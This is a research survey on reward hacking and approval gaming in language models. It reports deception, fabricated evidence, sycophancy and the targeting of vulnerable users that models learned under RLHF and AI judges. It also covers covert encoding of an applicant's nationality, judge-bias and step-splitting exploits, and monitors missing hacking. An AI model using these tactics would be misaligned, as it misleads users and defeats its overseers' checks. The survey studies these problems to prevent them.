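Suppose a chatbot advises a customer on which television to buy. In ordinary RLHF the customer rates the conversation when it ends, so the rating depends on how they expect the television to turn out. If U is how well the purchase serves them, the two kinds of rating are roughly

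foresight: the average of U over the outcomes the customer expects after the conversation

hindsight: the average of U over the outcomes a simulator predicts from the facts

The chatbot can raise a foresight rating by leading the customer to a better purchase or by making a bad one sound good. It can raise a hindsight rating only by changing what the customer does, provided the simulator doesn't see the conversation when it predicts the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to distort anything, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

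In the main experiment, the chatbot could see a table of three products, with a price and eight features for each, and the customer could not. The customer's utility was −1 for a purchase that missed their requirement, 0 for no purchase, and the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid for a suitable purchase. A larger language model played the customer, the rater and the simulator. When the rater scored conversations immediately, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, although none did. The chatbot trained on hindsight said that none of them had it, and satisfaction and utility both rose during its training.

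Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained each way. The participants rated the conversation on a five-point scale, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated the conversation again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
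| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Customers rated the two chatbots about equally before they learned the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, customers' first ratings did not correlate significantly with what they gained.

This is good evidence that hindsight can remove a large approval error, but the setting suits it, because the fault shows up as soon as the customer checks the product and the simulator has the correct table. A simulator for the painkiller question would need correct information about which drug is dangerous, and a developer who had such a simulator could use it to score the answer directly. A language model supplied all the ratings used in training, and the people in the study only tested the finished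 chatbots.

The evidence on sycophancy is weaker. Liang and colleagues used a general benchmark to test a chatbot trained only on shopping. Its sycophancy score (lower is better) differed only slightly, from 0.685 for the original model to 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight. The benchmark's average score for avoiding made-up facts changed more, rising from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight, which makes sense for a method that mainly taught the chatbot to stop inventing product features.

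Hindsight can also bring back the problem with the bridge. If a rater sees one simulated outcome for each option and only says which is better, the rater will prefer crossing 99 times out of 100, and the label for the remaining case won't show how bad the outcome was. This weakness is hard to see in the shopping task because the worst outcome there is an unsuitable television.

### When the outcome rewards the wrong thing

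Farquhar and colleagues used their loan task to show what can go wrong when approval depends on outcomes. A program generated the applications, labelling each one "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversing 30% of the labels at random. It then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. The agent earned 1 for a decision that matched the label and −1 for one that didn't. An agent that used only income and expenses could therefore expect an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per decision, while one that knew the applicant's nationality could earn 1 every time.

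Two summaries from the ordinarily trained agent show how tone could convey an applicant's nationality. The applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The agent credited her with a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh, but when only her nationality changed to English, it warned that her margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration.

In the rollout experiment, where a frozen model's loan decisions supplied the approval score, the myopically trained agent also slanted its summaries. Rewarding a summary for the decision it leads to stops the agent from coordinating with its later self, but it is a less reliable test of usefulness than it seems, because the frozen model also reacts to tone. Changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decision.

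A further test suggests that an agent can find this hack easily. Farquhar and colleagues gave the frozen model summaries written by the ordinarily trained agent at different points in its training. Early on, the agent's own decisions did little better than the frozen model's, so the slanted summaries already worked on a reader that had never trained with the agent. Later, the agent developed a code that it could read better than the frozen model could. Because the early hack needed only a single step, an agent trained myopically on the frozen model's results could learn it too.

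Checking the outcome helped in the shop and did harm in the loan office because the two outcomes measured different things. A customer who needs an 8K television does want one, so a good outcome in the shop was worth rewarding. The loan labels rewarded the agent for using nationality, which the designers wanted it to ignore, so checking the outcome carried that mistake into the summaries. An approver who read the summaries without seeing the result would have had no reason to prefer the biased ones.

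The customer in RLHS is like the frozen loan model in that the score depends on what each does after reading the agent's words. If the outcome measure has a flaw, a chatbot trained with RLHS can learn to steer customers towards purchases that exploit it. For example, a shop that counted a purchase as good unless the customer returned it would train its chatbot to recommend products that are inconvenient to return.

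Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, but they think keeping approval based on foresight is safer for future superhuman systems, because feedback from outcomes makes multi-step hacks possible again. This risk matters less for a chatbot that answers a single question than for an agent doing a long task.

They rank ways of constructing approval roughly by how much each depends on outcomes. They expect that the best choice will often be an approver who predicts how useful an action will be, assuming that the agent carries on, but without seeing what it does next. Letting the approver finish the task in a simulator ranks lower, because the agent can nudge the approver into unknowingly completing a hack. Letting the agent itself finish the task in the simulator ranks lower still, because with a perfect simulator the incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement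 learning. The ranking is based on judgement so far, and they leave testing it in a realistic setting to future work.

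## Evidence from chatbots trained on human ratings

Single-turn RLHF scores each response by itself, so if a chatbot learns to fool its raters, it can't have done so to earn a later reward. This makes single-turn RLHF a natural test of one-step approval gaming.

Approval alone can't settle the test, so researchers use tasks with known right answers, where they can count how often raters accept a wrong one. This is the false-positive rate, and it is part of the approval rate:

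approval rate = (share of right answers × rate at which raters accept them) + (share of wrong answers × false-positive rate)

If half the answers are wrong and the false-positive rate rises from 40% to 60%, approval increases by ten percentage points even though no answer has improved.

### Reading passages and writing programs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model received a question about a long passage, with two possible answers, then picked one and argued for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the right answer, and the wrong option was the incorrect choice with the most votes. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

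Human ratings were too expensive to collect during training, so the researchers used stand-ins. For the passages, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare responses from two models. For the programs, raters in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, slightly below the correlation of 0.63 between different raters' verdicts.

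Real people then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The ten programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

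Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but the raters' verdicts did:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

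The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two rates are for the same questions. In the first row, raters judging the trained model did worse than chance.

The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the increase either.

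The raters had only three minutes for each passage, though, and a passage of average length (5,000 tokens) takes roughly 15 minutes to read. Their error rate on the passages was above 40% before RLHF, so training had plenty of approval error to exploit. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' skill, so their results can't show how quickly the problem shrinks with better approvers.

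### What the models learned to do

On the passages, the model already invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more convincing, and one rater gave the model's made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing. The model also chose real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. Before RLHF, it sometimes started out arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other, which raters noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and their logical mistakes were harder to spot.

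The programs changed in a similar way. Before RLHF, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After RLHF, they could pass all of the rater's tests, usually three to five, which the model had never seen. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, and they were harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests. In one case, raters quickly caught a pre-RLHF program that passed 58.3% of the full test suite, but they accepted the post-RLHF version, which passed only 26.8%.

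To find the cause, the researchers repeated the training with an oracle reward for true correctness, which the model earned by choosing the right answer or passing every test. Correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than before. Both versions used reinforcement learning on single responses, so the difference must come from the score. Replacing A with V, in the notation used here, removed most of the incentive to mislead.

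On the passages, however, the oracle scored only the choice of answer. Training gave the model no reward for making its arguments convincing, whether honestly or not, and raters often marked themselves unsure. The control is therefore weaker evidence of what would happen if a careful person scored whole arguments. The programming version is a cleaner comparison, and raters' confidence became better calibrated there.

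An automated check also failed to reliably detect the misleading outputs. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, using a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the RLHF-trained programming model, it did little better than chance. This result covers only one kind of probe, but it suggests that detectors tested on planted deception may miss the misleading behavior that training on approval produces.

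### Did the setup cause the result?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect may come from bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to hack. In the passage task, the reward model was not given the passage. It scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so it could reward plausibility but could not check correctness.

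The model in training saw only the opening of the passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text was enough to answer each question, and in 86–88% of cases it judged that it wasn't. Since the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the judge scoring it couldn't recognize one, the model could improve its score only by sounding better.

They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer language model, revised prompts and the full passage for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This doesn't fit their claim that the missing text was the only cause of the hacking in their simulations. The new language model or the new prompts must have mattered too, which makes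 the original result look fragile.

According to the critique, Wen's team replied that they limited the information on purpose, because real raters also work with limited information. This is fair for the reward model, since a rater with three minutes reads only a fraction of the passage. But reading a fraction is different from reading nothing, and the original paper doesn't mention the restriction. The reply is a weaker reason for withholding most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question.

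This criticism applies less to the programming result, although about a third of the problem statements were also cut short and programs were limited to 384 tokens. The training reward depended only on passing two tests, not on making the code hard to read, so the length limit may help explain why the code was unreadable. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment or the human study.

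The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn from a flawed one-step score to mislead real people, including people who were not its approver in training, but weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this. The critics do accept that the incentive exists. The models were also small (seven billion parameters) and several generations old. A stronger model would find it easier to earn approval by being right, but also easier to write a convincing wrong answer, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

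*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF on other tasks, including a simulated marketplace. More than 80% of responses received the top rating after training, a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common in the marketplace: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with selected true statements).

### When raters reward agreement

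Sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, exploits a simpler weakness than a fabricated quotation does. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They also found, in existing comparison data, that human raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one.

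Wen and colleagues note that in the part of that study with human subjects, the prompt explicitly told the model to deceive them. The preference for convincing falsehoods therefore tells us more about how raters can be fooled than about what training produces without such a prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how raters' preferences can affect a model through training. If raters favour responses that accept the user's premise, a reward model can learn the rule "agreement is good", and training against it then increases agreement with false premises too.

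OpenAI ran into this problem in a commercial product, ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

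The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also named changes to memory and the use of fresher data as possible contributors. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

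The tests before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. In a small trial, thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences suggested that users liked the new model. If users overrate agreeable answers in training, they will also do so in a trial, and the approval error will look like an improvement in the results. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model based on the positive ratings.

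In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Ratings of long-term satisfaction might catch harms that a user notices only later, including lasting changes in the user. But if the training algorithm credits later satisfaction to earlier replies, it also restores the multi-step incentive that myopic training removes.

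### Sycophancy before anyone rates the model

Finding sycophancy in a finished chatbot doesn't show that training on ratings caused it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues made the most informative measurement of 2026 in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five families of open models. The checkpoints ranged from the base model, which has learned only to predict text, through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization to the released version.

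Researchers found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. One is capitulation, in which a model abandons an answer because the user objects. It was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint, including those from supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example responses and nobody scores its own responses. Ratings therefore can't be the only source of capitulation, although they may strengthen it.

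Yao and colleagues also measured how firmly a model held its answer before the user objected. A model that reasonably weighs the user's opinion should give up weakly held answers more often than firmly held ones. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the models trained beyond the base stage gave up both kinds equally often.

Many simpler measurements are harder to interpret. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a result by Laban and colleagues that asking "are you sure?" changed a model's answer in 46% of cases, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Some of those changes may have corrected a mistake. Phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion also changes the measured sycophancy substantially. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that this research doesn't check whether people perceive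 the responses as sycophantic, even though the concept is about how people are treated.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarizes work by Cheng and colleagues in which AI systems giving advice on personal relationships approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical. This suggests that the systems do agree with users too much, but it doesn't show which stage of training caused it.

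### Learning which users to mislead

Unlike paid raters, users have a personal stake in the answers they rate. Williams and colleagues studied training on feedback from simulated users and found that their models reliably learned extreme manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

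It may seem that errors affecting 2% of users should disappear in the average. They don't, because the policy chooses its action separately in each situation, and the situation includes what the user has written. Suppose a manipulative reply earns 1 from a vulnerable user and 0 from anyone else, while an honest reply always earns 0.8. A model that manipulated everyone would average 0.02, so training would quickly discourage it. But a model that manipulates only the vulnerable users averages

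0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.804

which is slightly better than the 0.8 it would earn by being honest with everyone. The gain is tiny on average, but in conversations with vulnerable users all of it favours manipulation.

Such behaviour is also easy to overlook, because a developer who reads 20 random conversations has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

The experiment is evidence of one-step gaming only to the extent that each rating rewards the reply it follows. If a training algorithm credits a rating to the whole conversation, the model can also learn to prepare a user over several turns, which is multi-step reward hacking. The targeting argument above holds in either case, so the study is better evidence about user feedback as a source of approval than about myopic training. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how many real people would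 respond as the vulnerable simulated users did.

### Rewarding persuasion itself

In the experiments so far, the designers wanted good answers and used approval as a substitute. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, instead rewarded a model directly for changing someone's mind. The model played the prosecutor in criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. It had three messages to persuade a second language model, acting as a juror, to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence was relatively easy to identify.

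If μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in conviction and μ₃ the belief after the third message, the reward, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, was

μ₃ − μ₀ = (μ₁ − μ₀) + (μ₂ − μ₁) + (μ₃ − μ₂)

The experiment was therefore not single-step, since an early message could increase the prosecutor's reward for later ones. In a myopic version, where each message earned only its own term of the sum, the prosecutor would have no reason to set up later messages, but it would still be rewarded for a fabricated fact that convinced the juror at once.

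Training raised the average change in an initially sceptical juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with four billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with eight billion. The number of fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. The reward didn't depend on whether the persuasion was honest. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror were among the techniques most strongly associated with larger changes in belief, though some honest techniques, such as logical argument, were also associated with them.

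The model was not always lying when it made up claims. When the researchers showed it those claims and asked whether the evidence supported them, it sometimes answered yes. It did so more often later in training, and more often when it was asked in its role as prosecutor.

The researchers then trained the models to recognize fabricated claims. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but used about as many dishonest techniques as before. Instructions and honest examples helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. A direct penalty of 0.3 for each type of dishonest technique worked better. It reduced the number of these techniques by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one, but both models ended up much less persuasive than when trained without it. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model improved the trade-off between honesty and persuasiveness.

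The same AI model played the juror, identified the dishonest techniques and imposed the penalty. Some of the improvement may therefore come from techniques the model failed to detect, which is a general weakness of AI judges. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because a threat is visible in the message itself, while detecting a distorted fact requires checking it against the evidence.

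## How learned reward models and AI judges are exploited

Developers can rarely afford to have people score every response during training. Even a small run of 300 updates, with 256 responses in each, needs 76,800 scores. So they build a scoring model from human ratings or a rubric (a written list of criteria) and train the agent against its scores. The agent can then exploit the scoring model's errors as well as the raters' own.

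Each comparison behind a reward model consists of a prompt x, the response the rater preferred, y⁺, and the rejected one, y⁻. In the standard method, as Liu, Xu and colleagues describe in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), training adjusts the score R to reduce

−log σ(R(x,y⁺) − R(x,y⁻))

where σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the rater prefers y⁺. A gap of 2, for example, gives a probability of 0.88. Training widens the gap for the pairs in the dataset, but the formula contains no reason for the preference. If raters preferred accurate answers and the accurate answers also happened to be longer, a model that scores length will fit the data almost as well as one that scores accuracy.

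Developers can make an AI judge without such training by giving a language model the rubric and the response and prompting it for a score. The judge's errors come from the model's existing biases and from whatever the rubric leaves out.

### Where the errors enter

Human labels are expensive, so they cover few problems. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM* that the most widely used dataset for scoring steps of mathematical reasoning contains 800,000 human labels but only 12,000 problems. They had a language model produce the labels instead. When they gave the model the correct final answer, it tended to mark flawed steps as correct if the solution ended up right. A majority vote over 16 separate checks, made without the answer, worked better. It matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, against 76% for a single check. The remaining 11% of voted labels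 were wrong by the researchers' standard, and a reward model trained on such labels learns from these errors too.

A second source of error is features that accompany quality without contributing to it. Length is the best-known example, and Liu and colleagues cite work in which chatbots trained with RLHF raised their scores by writing longer answers. A third source of error is responses unlike anything in the training data. Reward models often become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format changes, and training an agent against a reward model tends to change its responses in these ways.

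*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) shows how an agent can exploit a judge that can see the right answer. A model read a conversation and predicted what a person would say next. An AI judge compared the prediction with the person's actual reply and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information. During training the total score rose to about 1.4, or to about 1.8 if the model could reason before replying. Two people then compared generated replies with real ones, without knowing which was which. They never preferred the trained models' replies, but they preferred the original model's in 36.5% of its comparisons.

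The judge had rewarded verbose replies full of needless affirmations and tangents. Its criterion covered only whether the information was present, so extra content carried no penalty and made a reply more likely to include what the person had said. The trained models also became worse at predicting real replies, with the average log-probability they gave them falling from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with it. The human comparisons are clearer evidence, though, because log-probability can fall just because a model concentrates its predictions on one style.

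Similar problems arise when the system in training is itself a judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques and rewarded for matching critiques written by people. When the reward measured only how much of the human critique the model covered, the model wrote far too many criticisms. After the researchers switched to a measure that also penalized unmatched criticisms, the model repeated identical criticisms late in training. Its reward for the critiques rose while a separate reward for the outcome fell.

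### Planting a bias in the judge

A developer who sees a judge's scores rise usually can't tell how much of the rise is quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a setup in which they could. They describe a judge's score as

J = r_true + B + ε

where r_true is the true reward, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases and ε is random noise. B and ε together make up the approval error e. They affect training differently, because noise that has nothing to do with the response averages out over many samples, while a bias rewards the same feature every time.

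Wang and colleagues planted a bias because nobody can observe r_true and B separately in an ordinary judge. One AI judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second looked for a chosen feature and added 0.5 if it found that feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular output format. The researchers also list verbosity, sycophancy and self-certification, where a response includes an endorsement of itself, as known biases of AI judges. They planted none of these three directly, although self-praise is close to self-certification.

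They then trained a four-billion-parameter model on two tasks, following instructions and answering healthcare questions, with one planted feature per run. The model gave one response to each prompt and received one score, so any hacking happened within a single step. In six of the eight runs, the total score kept climbing after the rubric score had levelled off or begun to fall. The researchers dated the start of hacking to when both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses containing the feature had passed set thresholds.

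| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio in first 60 steps | Start of hacking (step) | Detector's estimate (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Healthcare | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Healthcare | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Healthcare | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |

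The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses before hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. Within each task, hacking started earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task itself makes such a feature more common, so the model encounters the bonus sooner. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern held when the researchers varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.

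Once hacking started, it usually spread fast, except in the case of the output format, which was hard for the model to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the right format in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%.

Hacking also made the models worse at their tasks. On a separate test of instruction following, the model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, while the one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, down from 31.7 before training. But on a general test in which another AI model compares responses, the self-praising model scored higher than the unbiased one, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the evaluator gave higher scores to responses with some of the same features that were rewarded in training. If so, a developer who checks one AI judge with another may miss the problem.

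This is good evidence of how a bias comes to dominate once a judge has it, but not of how large natural biases are. A bonus of 0.5 is large, given that the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success. The rubric score also came from an AI judge with unknown biases, so it only approximates true quality.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could use the training logs to find when hacking began. The agent saw the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compared early responses with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often the shortcut occurred and narrowed down when it had taken hold. The best version of the agent missed the reference step by 20 steps on average, mostly because of its error on the output-format run.

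Two simpler monitors, which examined each response in isolation, both missed all three healthcare runs, even though one of them could also see the scores. Self-praise may look normal in a single response, but not when a model has started doing it in nearly every one. All six runs contained hacking, with one planted bias each, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the monitors raise false alarms.

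### Which loopholes training finds

No hacking appeared in the other two runs. The model could easily write phrases of blessing, for example, but Wang and colleagues think such phrases were too rare in instruction-following responses for training to find the bonus in time. As in the loan experiment with the reversed penalty, an agent doesn't exploit a flaw it never triggers.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a measurement that developers can make before training. If the agent gives N responses per training step, a pattern that fools the judge will earn a reward in about

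exposure = N × p × FPR

of them. Here p is the share of the agent's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Suppose N is 256. A pattern that the judge always accepts, but which the agent writes once in 10,000 responses, earns one reward about every 39 steps. A pattern that the judge accepts half the time and the agent writes in 4% of responses earns about five rewards in every step.

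Lyu and colleagues used judges that compared answers to mathematical problems with a reference answer. Judges of this kind sometimes accept a lone punctuation mark, an opening phrase with no work after it, or a bare claim to be correct, and the study covered 14 such patterns. Before training, the agent, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced any of them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, even a judge that accepted all 14 would have rewarded one only about every 36 training steps. None of the three control runs showed any exploitation in 300 steps.

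To make exploitation possible, the researchers first fine-tuned the agent on examples that included the patterns. Each pattern appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, regardless of how often the judges accepted that pattern. They then trained the agent against seven judges. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 33 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and was the agent's most frequent pattern in only two.

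Six further runs tested the formula more strictly. In each, the researchers planted two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was weaker on one of the two factors. In two of these runs, for example, the agent produced the predicted winner only about three quarters as often as the other pattern, but the judge accepted it three times as often. The researchers recorded the formula's prediction before training, and it was correct in all six runs.

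Testing the judge alone still helps predict which patterns an agent will exploit. In the core runs, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in about 97% of comparisons, and a higher false-positive rate in about 94%. Overall accuracy is a much poorer guide. One judge, fine-tuned from another, was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the agent exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

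All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained agent solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training method gave eight answers to each problem and rewarded each answer relative to the others. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers, an accepted one pushes the agent with a strength of

√(7(1−q) / 8q)

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, so each accepted answer got a push of about 1.9. They accepted about two thirds of the answers to easy problems, which gives a push of about 0.7. An accepted trick therefore gets the largest push on problems where the agent can seldom earn the reward honestly. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, which may explain part of the difference.

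Blocking patterns one at a time helped little. The researchers repeated four runs, each with a rule that blocked one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the pattern that had taken hold in the original run did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that had originally taken hold, and a different one took hold instead, with delays of only 10 and 20 steps. Exposure before training also predicts only the first pattern to take hold. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it, because once the first pattern fills most of a group of answers, only one with a higher acceptance rate scores above the average.

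The agent was small, the answers were whole numbers, and in the main runs the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, so these results can't show how often exploitation arises by itself. The patterns are also odd strings that a model almost never writes unprompted. But chatbots use a confident tone and agree with the user all the time, so p is already high for loopholes like these, and the clean control runs should give developers little reassurance about them.

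### Scoring each step of the reasoning

In process supervision, a process reward model scores each step of a solution. Judging one step should be easier than judging a whole solution, but the agent can change its score by dividing the same solution into different steps.

In one of Rahman and colleagues' experiments, the reward for a correctly formatted solution was

0.4 × (k/n) + 0.6 × y

where k of the n steps pass the check and y is 1 if the reward model judges the whole solution correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose three of four steps pass. If the agent splits the three good steps into nine, then nine of ten pass, and the reward rises by 0.06 without any change in the mathematics. The agents learned to do this, breaking simple operations into more and more correct but needless steps.

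A different formula led to the opposite exploit. It divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so a correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as one long step earned 1. Agents packed everything into a single step, which left the process reward model no intermediate steps to check. When the researchers left out rules on format, agents also appended an unrelated, solved problem to their answers. The reward model scored that problem instead of the assigned one, so agents earned perfect scores while their accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

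With the format rules in place and a reward based only on the overall verdict, the best agent averaged 47.4% on six mathematical benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained by checking its final answers against the correct ones. A reward model with serious loopholes can therefore still be a useful approver if developers find and close them.

How a training algorithm combines the scores of reasoning steps also affects hacking. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) credited each reasoning step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Steps that only talked about the problem scored better than attempts to solve it, and the model learned to think without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25. When they instead gave a solution the score of its worst step, adding reasoning steps could no longer raise the total, and hacking did not appear until training step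 270.

Neither version is myopic, because both let a later step's score affect earlier ones. But the hack that appeared at step 270 didn't require a sequence of steps. The agent gave empty or irrelevant replies, such as a thank-you. The reward model gave them high scores because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on the process reward model alone.

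Supplying the correct answers to about a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average on five benchmarks from 49.3% to 53.3%. But in another run, with the process rewards doubled, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive answers, and training collapsed within five updates. The reward model didn't detect the repetition because its training data contained no similar examples.

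Liu and colleagues report that process reward models are often better than models that score only the whole solution at picking the best of many finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear when they supply the reward for training. In one comparison, GPT-4 reached 78.2% on a mathematical benchmark when a process reward model picked among its solutions, and 72.4% when a whole-solution model did. Picking among finished solutions is an easier test, because the model that wrote them was not trained to get high scores from the reward model. Good results on this test are therefore weak evidence that a reward model will remain reliable as an approver.

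### A learned approver in MONA

In Camera Dropbox, the block-pushing grid, Heath's best run with a learned approver showed no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. The approver in that run used two simple classifiers. Given a move, one predicted whether the agent would go on to behave as intended, and the other predicted whether it would go on to hack. The approval score was the first prediction minus the second.

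The classifiers may have had serious flaws that the agent never came across, because an agent that mostly fails at the task seldom gets the chance to hack. Heath suggests that the classifiers may have been too noisy to train any coherent behaviour, good or bad.

The run was also very short, at 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Stopping early can be misleading, as neither of Wang and colleagues' two self-praise runs would have shown any hacking if the researchers had stopped at step 400. Heath says longer training might bring back either the intended behaviour or the hacking. The grid was only four by four and offered few moves, so there was little opportunity for an unusual move to fool the classifiers.

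The hacking rate also doesn't measure one-step approval gaming, because it counts only the camera trick, which takes several steps. If an agent learned to make moves that the classifiers overrate but never got a block into the hole, it would count as failing the task, and its hacking rate would be zero.

A better test would train the agent until it completed the task nearly as often with learned approval as with exact approval, and would repeat this over many runs. It would also track the classifiers' scores alongside the true return, since approval that rises while the return stays flat would be a sign of gaming. Heath lists longer training and repeated runs as the next steps.

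## Whether the approver should read the agent's own justification

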